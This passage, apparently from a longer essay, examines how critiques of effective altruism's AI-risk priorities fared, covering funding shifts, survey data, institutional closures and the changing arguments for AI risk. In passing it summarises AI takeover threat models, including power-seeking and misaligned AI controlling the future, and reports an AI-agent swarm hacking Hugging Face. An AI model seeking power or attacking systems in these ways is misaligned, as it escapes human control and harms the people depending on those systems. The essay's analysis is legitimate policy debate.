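While still at GPI, Thorstad also asked for $1,000 to run his blog for two years. He applied through Manifund, a website where donors choose which projects to support. He was spending about $250 a year on web hosting, $100 on Twitter and $200 on software that read the posts aloud, and a designer had drawn his logo for free. He warned donors that he "might be among the worst people ever born" if they thought the near-term risk to humanity was very high.

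Austin Chen, who helped to run Manifund, gave about $2,000 to Thorstad's blog within twelve hours. When his colleague Rachel Weinberg asked why he had gone over the target, Chen replied that he had many disagreements with Thorstad but thought the blog kept effective altruist and longtermist causes "honest". He agreed that the movement neglected peer review, but disagreed with Thorstad's criticism of Wytham Abbey, a country house that an effective altruist charity had bought for events. He also liked how Thorstad responded to comments. On reflection, Chen thought he had been hasty, perhaps because he had been comparing the sum with much larger grants, and said he might have cut it to $1,000 if there had been a convenient way. Thorstad later told his donors about his new posts and said he was "all set for now".

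Chen didn't claim that the blog would change where he or anyone else put their money. He wanted someone to be checking, and $2,000 was a low price for that.

Thorstad also lists talks at three of the movement's conferences, in Cambridge, in Oxford and online. He explained his doubts about an intelligence explosion at the online conference in 2024 and to an AI safety reading group. Open Philanthropy had earlier asked him and Garfinkel to review Carlsmith's report. Thorstad told Haimes that some of its staff took the singularity paper seriously enough to try to answer it with their own mathematical models.

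### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing approaches to studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They focused on what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered the oldest and by far the most influential in the field. They thought it mixed particular moral values into what is supposed to be an analysis of risks. The approach favours differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. They asked why that should be more feasible than simply banning the dangerous ones.

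Thorstad thinks the danger from AI is much smaller than the movement believes. Cremer and Kemp instead objected to the methods for studying the danger and to the small number of people who decide what to do about it. One reader took them to be suggesting that humanity could choose not to build human-level AI at all, a view that people who think AI is harmless would be unlikely to hold.

When Cremer and Kemp's paper came out, Cremer (2021) described in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, how they had come to publish it. They had written 28 versions and consulted more than twenty reviewers, choosing about half because they expected them to be sceptical. Many of the effective altruists among the reviewers argued carefully and improved the paper, but others accused the pair of lacking rigour or having bad intentions. Cremer wrote that they had lost sleep, friends,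 collaborators and mentors over the paper.

Cremer's most serious charge was that some reviewers, often senior scholars, told her and Kemp that the community already welcomed criticism and then tried to prevent them from publishing. These reviewers said in private that anyone who criticised the movement's central figures might be unable to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether this was true, but Cremer thought that if people in a field believed it, the field was "neither free nor fair". Several effective altruists privately thanked the pair for writing what they wouldn't have dared to write themselves.

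MacAskill replied while on holiday, after only skimming the paper. He was sorry that the critics had lost time and energy because people had discouraged them, and he offered to fund or otherwise help anyone who wanted to write thorough criticism of effective altruism or longtermism. A funder named Nick wrote that the paper wouldn't count as "a black mark" against the critics or their institutions in any of his decisions. A commenter from Open Philanthropy agreed with Nick, said the paper made some valid points, and added that whoever had predicted that funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which pools donations for the movement's causes, said he also wanted to fund critiques.

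These replies and Cremer's account can both be true. She said that senior researchers put pressure on her because they expected funders to retaliate, not that any funder had threatened her. Researchers can fear even tolerant funders, and that fear can be enough to stop them from publishing. The public assurances were useful to later critics, but Cremer and Kemp had needed them before they published. Assurances are also hard to check, since a researcher whose application fails will rarely learn whether an old paper counted against it.

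The account is limited as evidence because it comes from one of the two people who felt wronged and names none of the senior scholars. One commenter, Rubi, asked what "tried to prevent" meant in practice, whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and whether the authors the paper criticised had been angry or had taken any action. Cremer's post doesn't settle these questions.

Rubi also thought the paper had provoked hostility because it was badly argued. In Rubi's view, it covered too much and often asserted a conclusion with a citation or two instead of defending it. Rubi opposed punishing people for criticising the dominant view, but thought it proper for poor criticism to harm an author's prospects, and said funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong arguments that would do harm if people believed them. Another commenter called this a "dictatorial responsibility".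 A third, Guy, didn't want funding to depend on agreement with the funders' views. A reader replied that an animal rights charity should surely be allowed to prefer applicants who care about animals.

The reader is right about a charity that exists to act on a belief, but a funder that pays researchers to find out whether the belief is true spoils the result by choosing people who already accept it. Most of the commenters would probably have accepted a rule that funders should judge the quality of the work and ignore its conclusions. As Rubi acknowledged, this is difficult when funders have to judge an attack on their own school of thought. Thorstad used the movement's own methods and published in journals that its philosophers respect, so even people who rejected his conclusions could recognise his skill. Cremer and Kemp rejected some of those methods, which made it harder for effective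 altruists to tell whether their arguments were bad or just unfamiliar.

Cremer had also asked for changes in how the movement was run. She wanted it to break up its big funding bodies, protect whistle-blowers, give ordinary members some control over grants, and depend less on technology billionaires. Less than a year later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest donors. Forum writers returned to her post in the following weeks. *If EA Community-Building Could Be Net-Negative, What Follows?*, a forum post, recommended adopting her proposals, and its author was surprised that effective altruists had discussed them so little in public. MacAskill had offered money for criticism within days, but the movement was much slower to consider a proposal to take control away from grantmakers.

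### What Ord and Bostrom said

Ord had answered Thorstad at length on the forum, although Thorstad had also criticised Ord's book on his blog.

Bostrom said less about particular critics. In 2024 he was promoting *Deep Utopia*, a book about a world in which superintelligence has turned out well, and some people took this as a sign that he had become more hopeful. He told Asterisk that "there has been no fundamental shift in my thinking", and that he had written *Superintelligence* when exploring the dangers seemed urgent and was now covering another part of the subject. He was answering a question about his optimism, not about Garfinkel or Thorstad, but his answer strongly suggests that a decade of objections had not changed his main view.

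Another criticism of Bostrom had larger practical effects. In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt resigned from FHI with a gentle letter that praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. He shared it with FHI staff and some allies, and it reached the philosophy faculty, though not through him. Bostrom thought the letter well-meant but "a bit of a facepalm", and blamed it on the extreme openness of effective altruist culture. He said it had set FHI back by about a year in its dealings with the university. People who warned colleagues to keep criticism private were therefore sometimes right that it could do harm, though in this case the harm came from Oxford and not from a funder.

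### The end of the two institutes

Oxford closed FHI, and nobody involved has suggested that criticism of its ideas played a part. The faculty of philosophy froze hiring and fundraising from 2020, and FHI never spent a large part of Open Philanthropy's biggest grant. FHI's staff thought the rules were meant to strangle them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former staff member, wrote that FHI constantly "incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Staff had irritated the university by travelling without risk assessments and using Gmail instead of its email system. FHI asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff said the request was badly received.

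In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had written in 1996 and published it himself, because he had learned that someone else was about to release it. Oxford suspended him and investigated, and told him that August that it did not consider him a racist. Late that year the Faculty of Philosophy announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The researcher Lewis Hammond learned of the closure from a university IT worker in March 2024. FHI closed on 16 April.

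Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute, and that the email had played no part. Oxford hasn't contradicted him. In its statement, it said only that it regularly considers the best structures for research and had decided to close FHI after doing so. At a pub gathering, Ord called FHI's closure "overdetermined".

In November 2024 *Asterisk* noted that GPI had survived under the same faculty, and described it as less zany and easier for academics to understand. GPI closed eight months later, at the end of July 2025. Its farewell page doesn't give a reason. By then Vivalt had succeeded Greaves as director. She explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to run it. In December 2024 Thorstad was planning to write about the declining role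 of global priorities research in many parts of the movement.

Ord moved to the Oxford Martin School, where he works on AI governance. Thorstad is now at Vanderbilt and is also affiliated with a research group at the Australian National University. When he applied to Manifund, he said the Templeton Foundation, which is not an effective altruist funder, was paying for some of his unrelated work. He is writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, that brings his objections together and will end by arguing for work on nearer-term problems.

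## Whether the critiques changed priorities

In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel asked how much of the movement's portfolio AI would take up "five or ten years down the road". AI's share of the largest funder's giving has since grown about tenfold. The evidence about AI has also changed a great deal, so this growth alone doesn't show that anyone ignored the critics.

### Where the money goes

Garfinkel put AI at about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants. The funder was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and its head of grants for AI and biosecurity gave recent totals for AI safety in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger wrote that its giving across all causes rose by over 50% in 2025, to more than $1 billion. Ben Smith reported in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*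 (2026) that it was on track for $2 billion in 2026.

| Year | AI safety | All causes | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | – | – | about 5% |
| 2024 | $168 million | roughly $670 million | about a quarter |
| 2025 | $351 million | over $1 billion | about a third |
| 2026 (expected) | over $1 billion | $2 billion | about half |

The early shares are rough. Garfinkel didn't say whether his 5% referred to money or to the number of grants, and the 2024 total is an inference from Berger's growth rate. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives a higher figure of $400 million for 2025, but that includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. By the bulletin's count, Coefficient Giving provided more than two-thirds of the listed funders' AI safety money that year, so funding for the field depends heavily on one organisation's judgement.

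Spending on causes other than AI safety roughly doubled, from about $500 million in 2024 to about $1 billion in 2026, so AI's share didn't grow at the expense of their funding. GiveWell announced in *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) that Coefficient Giving would provide $1 billion for its work, which is mainly on health in poor countries. Jacco (2025), in *Historical EA funding data 2025 update*, had suspected that AI was drawing money away from global health, but stopped endorsing some of the update's conclusions after readers supplied missing figures.

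In March 2026 Berger wrote that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, but in August alone the funder committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. EA Funds, which pools smaller donations, has also started a Transformative AI Fund with a full-time team.

### What members think

In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018*, 65% of members rated global poverty as a top or near-top priority, and between 31% and 48% rated AI that highly. In Pedersen and Moss's *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, the figure was about 70% for both causes, with 35% of members calling AI a top priority and 30% calling global health one. So AI caught up mostly by gaining support, although Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* had found that average ratings of global poverty were falling.

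Different people answer the survey each year, so these figures can't show how many individuals changed their minds. *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* has better evidence. It reports that 42% of members had changed the cause they favoured, and that 54% of those had moved towards long-term or catastrophic risks. This second group, about 23% of all members, moved before Garfinkel's long interview or any of Thorstad's papers.

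Pedersen and Moss also asked whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. Average agreement fell by only about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale between 2022 and 2024, when Thorstad published much of his criticism. Support for work on AI risk rose over the same period. One reader suggested that many members now fear an AI catastrophe within ten years and don't need to appeal to future generations to justify trying to prevent it.

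The reply was that people who rate AI highly give almost twice as much of their imagined budget to "longtermist" causes. But the survey's label for those causes was "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", which someone worried only about people now alive might also choose. Better evidence is that members who agree with the statement about the long-term future rate AI higher. The two beliefs are still correlated, even though agreement with the statement is falling slightly while support for prioritizing AI grows.

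Highly engaged members give AI risk higher priority than less engaged members do. They are presumably also the most likely to have read Garfinkel and Thorstad, which suggests the critiques did little to lower its priority among them. But they have also read the most arguments for prioritising AI risk, and concern about it may be part of why they became engaged.

### Careers advice

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) announced that it would focus on the transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work. It would keep its existing articles on other causes but did not expect to publish new ones unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. Its job board would still list other work but hold it to a higher standard.

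80,000 Hours gave three reasons for focusing more on AGI. It considered AGI by 2030 plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier. It saw a chance to influence AGI before governments settled laws and norms, and it thought it was well placed to help people use that chance. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), on its own website, gave a looser date, "within the next decade".

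80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and accepted that others might disagree about how soon AGI would come or how dangerous it would be. It said it might reconsider if it learned something new about the likely path of AI or its own impact. These were only examples, but both concern future events. Thorstad mostly objects to the reasoning that connects powerful AI with catastrophe, and the next few years of AI progress may not show whether that reasoning was sound.

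Many readers were sorry to lose general advice. One, who was excited about the new direction, argued that 80,000 Hours should have launched it under another name, because nobody could quickly replace thirteen years of work on a site that served every cause. A forum writer complained that the organisation was in effect declaring the analysis of priorities finished. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours replied that people have always needed some intermediate goal in order to do good.

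An intermediate goal needs checking from time to time, though Koehler is right that nobody can aim at "the good" directly. 80,000 Hours also said it would do little or no research into careers outside AI, so it will know less about the alternatives if it ever wants to compare them again. Garfinkel worried in 2020 about steering a budding biologist away from work on pandemics. 80,000 Hours still says not everyone should work on AI, but it now hopes somebody else will found a service for people who want to work on biological or nuclear risks for reasons other than AI.

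### MacAskill's change of emphasis

Unusually, MacAskill himself moved towards the priority he had questioned. In 2019 he thought it very unlikely that the present was the most influential time in history, and saw a strong case for investing money so that wiser people could spend it later. In 2025 he and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at the research organisation Forethought, published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

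MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that AI able to do research could drive a century's worth of technological progress in a few years. People would then face a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions about new weapons of mass destruction, dictators who rely on AI instead of loyal soldiers, claims to resources in space, and the moral status of digital minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought later AI couldn't solve all these problems, so people should start preparing now.

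This is close to the lock-in view MacAskill had doubted, but it doesn't require the present to be the most influential time ever. It also weakens his case for waiting. Money invested at 5% a year grows about 130-fold in a century. If a century's technological progress takes only four years, the same money grows by 22% before the important decisions are made. Investment returns would probably rise during such a boom, but a donor would still have very little time to become wiser. The argument therefore works even for someone who shares MacAskill's low prior, as long as they think an explosion fairly likely within the next few decades.

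Thorstad would dispute that last condition. But many of his objections are to the idea of machines thousands of times more intelligent than people, which is a much stronger claim than a century of progress in a few years. MacAskill still did not accept the classic argument, and his list of dangers goes well beyond a machine with the wrong goal.

### Same priority, new reasons

Adamczewski, then at FHI, had already noticed in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) that people gave quite different reasons for working on AI. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on alignment, a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. Much like Garfinkel, he thought the conclusion depended on the jump.

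Later arguments lacked one or more of these features. The table follows Adamczewski's essay, except for the last row, which adds Carlsmith's report from two years later.

| Argument | Source of the danger | Does it need a sudden jump? | Would the result be existential? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | One AI with the wrong goals | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano and Katja Grace | Many misaligned AIs spread through the economy, so that human values slowly lose influence | No | Unclear |
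| Misuse | People using AI to do harm | No | Rarely |
| War | AI making conflict between great powers more likely | No | Rarely |
| Value erosion | Competition wearing away what people care about | No | Rarely |
| Carlsmith | AI systems seeking power | No | Yes |

A commenter questioned the entry for war, arguing that countries race for AI because they expect a first-mover advantage, in part because they think AI's abilities will grow suddenly. That is true of some arms races, but Garfinkel's example of AI that finds hidden missiles would be dangerous even if the technology improved gradually.

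At a conference in January 2019, the researcher Richard Ngo realised that the various reasons for AI safety were not aspects of one idea, as he had assumed. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) he counted at least six arguments, any one of which a person could believe without the others. He considered three explanations for the change in the arguments. One was that people had misread the early writers, or that those writers had overemphasised some of their beliefs, so that only the emphasis had shifted. He thought either of the other two would be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety, and he would have been surprised if any one of the three explained most of the change. The following year he restated the case for AI risk, comparing advanced AI to a second intelligent species that might take control of the future from humanity.

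80,000 Hours put AI first in 2016, when *Superintelligence* was the main published case for AI risk, and kept it there as the arguments changed. By Garfinkel's test, this was a warning sign. Members' ratings of AI have risen steadily since the survey first included it.

How serious this was depends on whether people became less confident while the old argument was failing and the new ones were still undeveloped. According to *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old one, and most of the new dangers would rarely be existential. Carlsmith wrote the first long and careful replacement in 2021. If the movement had matched its commitment to its published arguments, it would probably have hesitated between 2018 and 2021, as Garfinkel did when he cut his own estimate tenfold. Neither the surveys nor the rankings show any hesitation.

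The defenders' best reply is that they had good reasons which nobody had written up, though outsiders couldn't check those.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* shows how far the case for AI risk has since spread. For each argument, it gives the main steps, some objections and a list of people who have discussed it favourably. One argument is that people will build highly capable AI with goals at odds with human welfare, which will end up controlling the future. One objection is that the same reasoning seems to apply to corporations, which haven't destroyed humanity.

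It is a good sign that readers find the objections next to the argument. But someone with several arguments for a conclusion can give up any one of them and keep the conclusion. Adamczewski had asked people to say which arguments motivated them, because otherwise critics could refute an argument that nobody was relying on.

The reasons funders and career advisers give have changed again since then. Berger described the original case to Smith as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". His funder's main reason now is that AI is improving fast and transformative systems may arrive within a few years. This looks less like motivated reasoning than the earlier shift, since outsiders can check the progress. Berger used to work on global health and doubted that AI was as important as his colleagues thought. In his letter, he wrote that he had expected progress to slow each year and had been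 wrong each time. He also admitted in a footnote that extrapolating from recent success is how investment bubbles form.

### Answered, overtaken, absorbed or passed over

If defenders had answered the critiques, the people setting priorities should be able to cite the answers, and the critics should have made some concessions. Sevilla, Ord and Carlsmith, among others, did give real answers, and by 2023 Garfinkel had made some concessions on leverage.

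80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving announced their expansions without mentioning the critics or any replies to them. Neither announcement included a cost-effectiveness estimate, with or without background risk. Announcements aren't the natural place for either, and a funder may have unpublished estimates. Still, when a forum reader asked for any longtermist estimate revised in response to Thorstad, nobody offered one. The replies may have reassured people who already favoured AI work, but there is no evidence that they affected the decisions to expand.

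The timing fits much better with the idea that AI progress overtook the critiques. Spending on AI safety rose sharply soon after AI improved, more than doubling in 2025, and will nearly triple in 2026. Coefficient Giving attributed the urgency to new capabilities, AI agents that write software, and the revenue of AI companies, as well as to new donors it expects to enter the field. Berger and MacAskill, both former doubters, moved towards AI.

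Progress in AI answers only some of the objections. It largely answers the suggestion that people should leave the problem to a later generation. It has less effect on the probability of catastrophe, as the reviews of Carlsmith's report show. If every reviewer became certain that powerful planning systems will be possible by 2070 and left their other five probabilities alone, each reviewer's estimate of catastrophe would still be the product of those five.

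| Reviewer | Chance such systems become possible, in the original review | Original total | Total if it were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 5% | 8% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |

Garfinkel's estimate would more than triple. Thorstad's would rise by only a third, because his doubts were mostly about the later steps.

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, to help analyse the attack. Berger told Smith that the world was now seeing what his colleagues had predicted years before. The hack was also the kind of public, non-catastrophic failure that Garfinkel had expected to come first. It is some evidence against the view that aligned systems would be almost as easy to build as misaligned ones, but much weaker evidence that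 humanity would permanently lose control.

Some of what the critics wanted became part of the case for AI safety. Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, and Coefficient Giving spreads its grants across many possible futures instead of relying on one theory of how AI could go wrong. Berger also reported in his letter that its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, partly because better models had made safety experiments more useful. Garfinkel had hoped gradual progress would help in roughly this way.

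It is doubtful that the critics caused much of this, because some of the changes came first. Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption that AI capabilities would jump suddenly before Adamczewski wrote in 2019. Garfinkel recommended their writing in his 2018 talk to anyone who doubted such jumps, so he was partly passing on a revision that AI safety researchers had already begun. Berger attributes the change in research to better AI rather than better arguments. Thorstad's paper on the singularity also seems not to have persuaded people to stop reasoning about an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the term in their title, and Coefficient Giving now has a team planning for transformative AI within a few years.

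AI progress gave people a reason to spend more regardless of Thorstad's work, so it is hard to tell whether they ignored it or read it and weren't persuaded. Biosecurity is a better test. Thorstad recalculated an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie and found that, on a pessimist's own assumptions, preventing pandemics was less cost-effective than global health. Snyder-Beattie now runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, whose grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and had passed $150 million in 2026 with several months of the year left.

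The test is imperfect, because AI may also make it easier to engineer a disease, and the programme needn't rest on a calculation from 2017. But shorter AI timelines don't weaken the point about background risk. If anything they strengthen it, since a pandemic programme protects less of the future if AI is likely to end that future anyway. A public estimate that took this into account would have been easy to produce, but there is no sign of one.

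The likely explanation differs by critic. AI progress accounts for most of the growth in spending, and it made MacAskill's case for waiting outdated. Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden jump in AI capabilities matched changes the field was already making. Thorstad's work on the value of reducing risk is the criticism the movement most likely ignored. None of this explains why 80,000 Hours already ranked AI first in 2016, before most of that progress and all of the critiques discussed here.

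Institutions had some ordinary reasons not to respond to Thorstad's calculations. Berger wrote that with larger budgets his funder needed to think less about small trade-offs between causes, which is where a figure like Thorstad's would matter most. Academic philosophy also offered few other critiques to respond to. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that systematically opposed the case for AI risk, though Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on that risk.

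Even theoretical work that takes AI risk seriously is hard to turn into funding decisions. Carlsmith and two other researchers who worked on the larger questions about AI, Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, left Coefficient Giving in 2025. Berger regretted losing them, but wrote that there is a large gap between a high-quality theoretical paper on using AI for safety research and a funding plan, and that he needed more people who could close it.
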